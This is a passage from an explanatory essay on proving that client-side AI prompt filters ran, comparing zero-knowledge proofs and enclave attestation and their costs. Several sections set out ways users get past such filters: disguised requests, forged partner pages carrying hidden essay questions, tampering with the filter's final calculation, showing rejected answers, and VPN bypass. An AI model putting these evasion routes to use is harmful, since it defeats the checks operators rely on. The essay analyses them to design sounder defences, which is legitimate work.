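But a filter can be much smaller than these models. If Sable's proving time fell in proportion to the number of weights and tokens, a filter with 0.8 billion weights could prove its verdict on 500 tokens in about 0.3 seconds on the same graphics card. This estimate is optimistic because some of the work doesn't shrink with the model, and a laptop would be many times slower. Still, it suggests that proving a small learned filter's verdict may become practical, whereas the obfuscation that could hide a filter's signing key is far from practical.

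Most of these systems let a company prove to its customers which model answered them without revealing the model's weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), anyone checking a FlashProve proof needs the question and the answer, while the weights stay secret. A client-side filter needs the reverse, because everyone has its weights and only the prompt is private. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and its proofs reveal some information about the computation, which includes the prompt. A proof could in theory hide the prompt instead of the weights, but somebody has to build an efficient system that does so.

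The proofs also work with whole numbers. Language models normally use rounded fractions and can give slightly different results on different machines. Solberg therefore converted the model to whole-number arithmetic, and the converted model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. A filter's developer can avoid this mismatch by converting the filter first, measuring the converted version's accuracy and shipping only that version.

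Checking only a sample of the computation is a poor way to verify a filter. By default, Song's method can accept a response even if just under half of the computation is wrong. It is designed to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, which makes most of the computation wrong. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output. But a traveller only needs to change a rejection into an acceptance, and altering the filter's last calculation may be enough.

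### What neither kind of evidence covers

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs show that the filter ran, but not that its verdict was right. If the filter accepts a disguised essay request, the request gets valid evidence, as it would with the signing filter. An enclave could hide the filter's weights from a traveller searching for a wording that the filter accepts, whereas the filter is public in the basic zero-knowledge design.

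The text that the filter examines may also be fake, even if it matches the request. Suppose the operator offers free answers about any page from a partner hotel, and the filter checks that the page belongs to a partner. The traveller can write a page that looks like a partner's and put an essay question in it. The evidence shows which text the filter examined, but not where the text came from. According to *SoK*, the survey of AI on phones, a basic feature of on-device systems is that the user controls what the device records before the model receives it.

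A signature from the source can solve part of this problem. If the hotel signed its pages, the client could prove that the filter had accepted a page with the hotel's signature. But this requires the hotel's cooperation, and it doesn't work for anything that only the traveller can observe or supply.

Proof that an output filter ran also doesn't stop the client from displaying an answer the filter rejected. A proof can therefore enforce the filter's decision only when somebody else withholds something, such as the model's answer, until the proof arrives. If the model runs on the hostile user's device, nobody else can withhold the answer.

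Users can also bypass the filter entirely. Grubbs and colleagues acknowledge that a pupil could do this at school with a VPN, which hides the real destination inside another encrypted connection. They did not try to prevent this. They wanted a default that respects both the network's rules and its users' privacy, and they argue that blocking every workaround would turn filtering into censorship.

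### When a proof is worth its cost

The travel operator's server already reads every prompt, so it can run the topic filter itself. This gives the operator a stronger guarantee than evidence from the laptop, and it saves honest travellers the delay and battery power needed to make a proof.

A proof could still save the server some computing if checking it took less work than running the filter. Attestation may meet this condition, since Jin and colleagues' reports took 5 milliseconds to check, whereas Llama Guard 3 took about 420 milliseconds without an enclave, though some of that was network delay. In exchange for less computing, the operator would depend on hardware in the traveller's hands. That might be acceptable for school essays, as long as the server also filtered a random sample of requests.

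A server needs at least 17 to 19 seconds of processor time to check a current large-model proof from FlashProve or Sable, while BrowseSafe-Guard, Perplexity's small injection filter, examined a web page in about a fifth of a second on a graphics processor. Proofs about a small filter should be quicker to check, but checking would have to be very quick to save the operator any computation compared with running the filter on the server.

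Proof is more useful when the party enforcing the rule can't see the text. A bank might let its staff use an outside chatbot but require proof that no message contains a customer's card number. At present the bank would have to decrypt and read every conversation. With a system like Zombie, it could check the proofs instead. The rule is simple enough that proving compliance takes about a second. If an employee disguises a card number to get it past the filter, the bank can discipline them.

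A proof can also be useful when the filter needs private data that isn't in the request. For example, a company might give its travellers a confidential spending limit and want the travel operator to refuse any booking above it. The company signs the limit so that the traveller can't substitute a higher one, and the traveller's laptop proves that the price is no higher than the signed limit. The operator learns that the booking is allowed but not what the limit is. This proof covers one signature and one comparison, so it needs no neural network.
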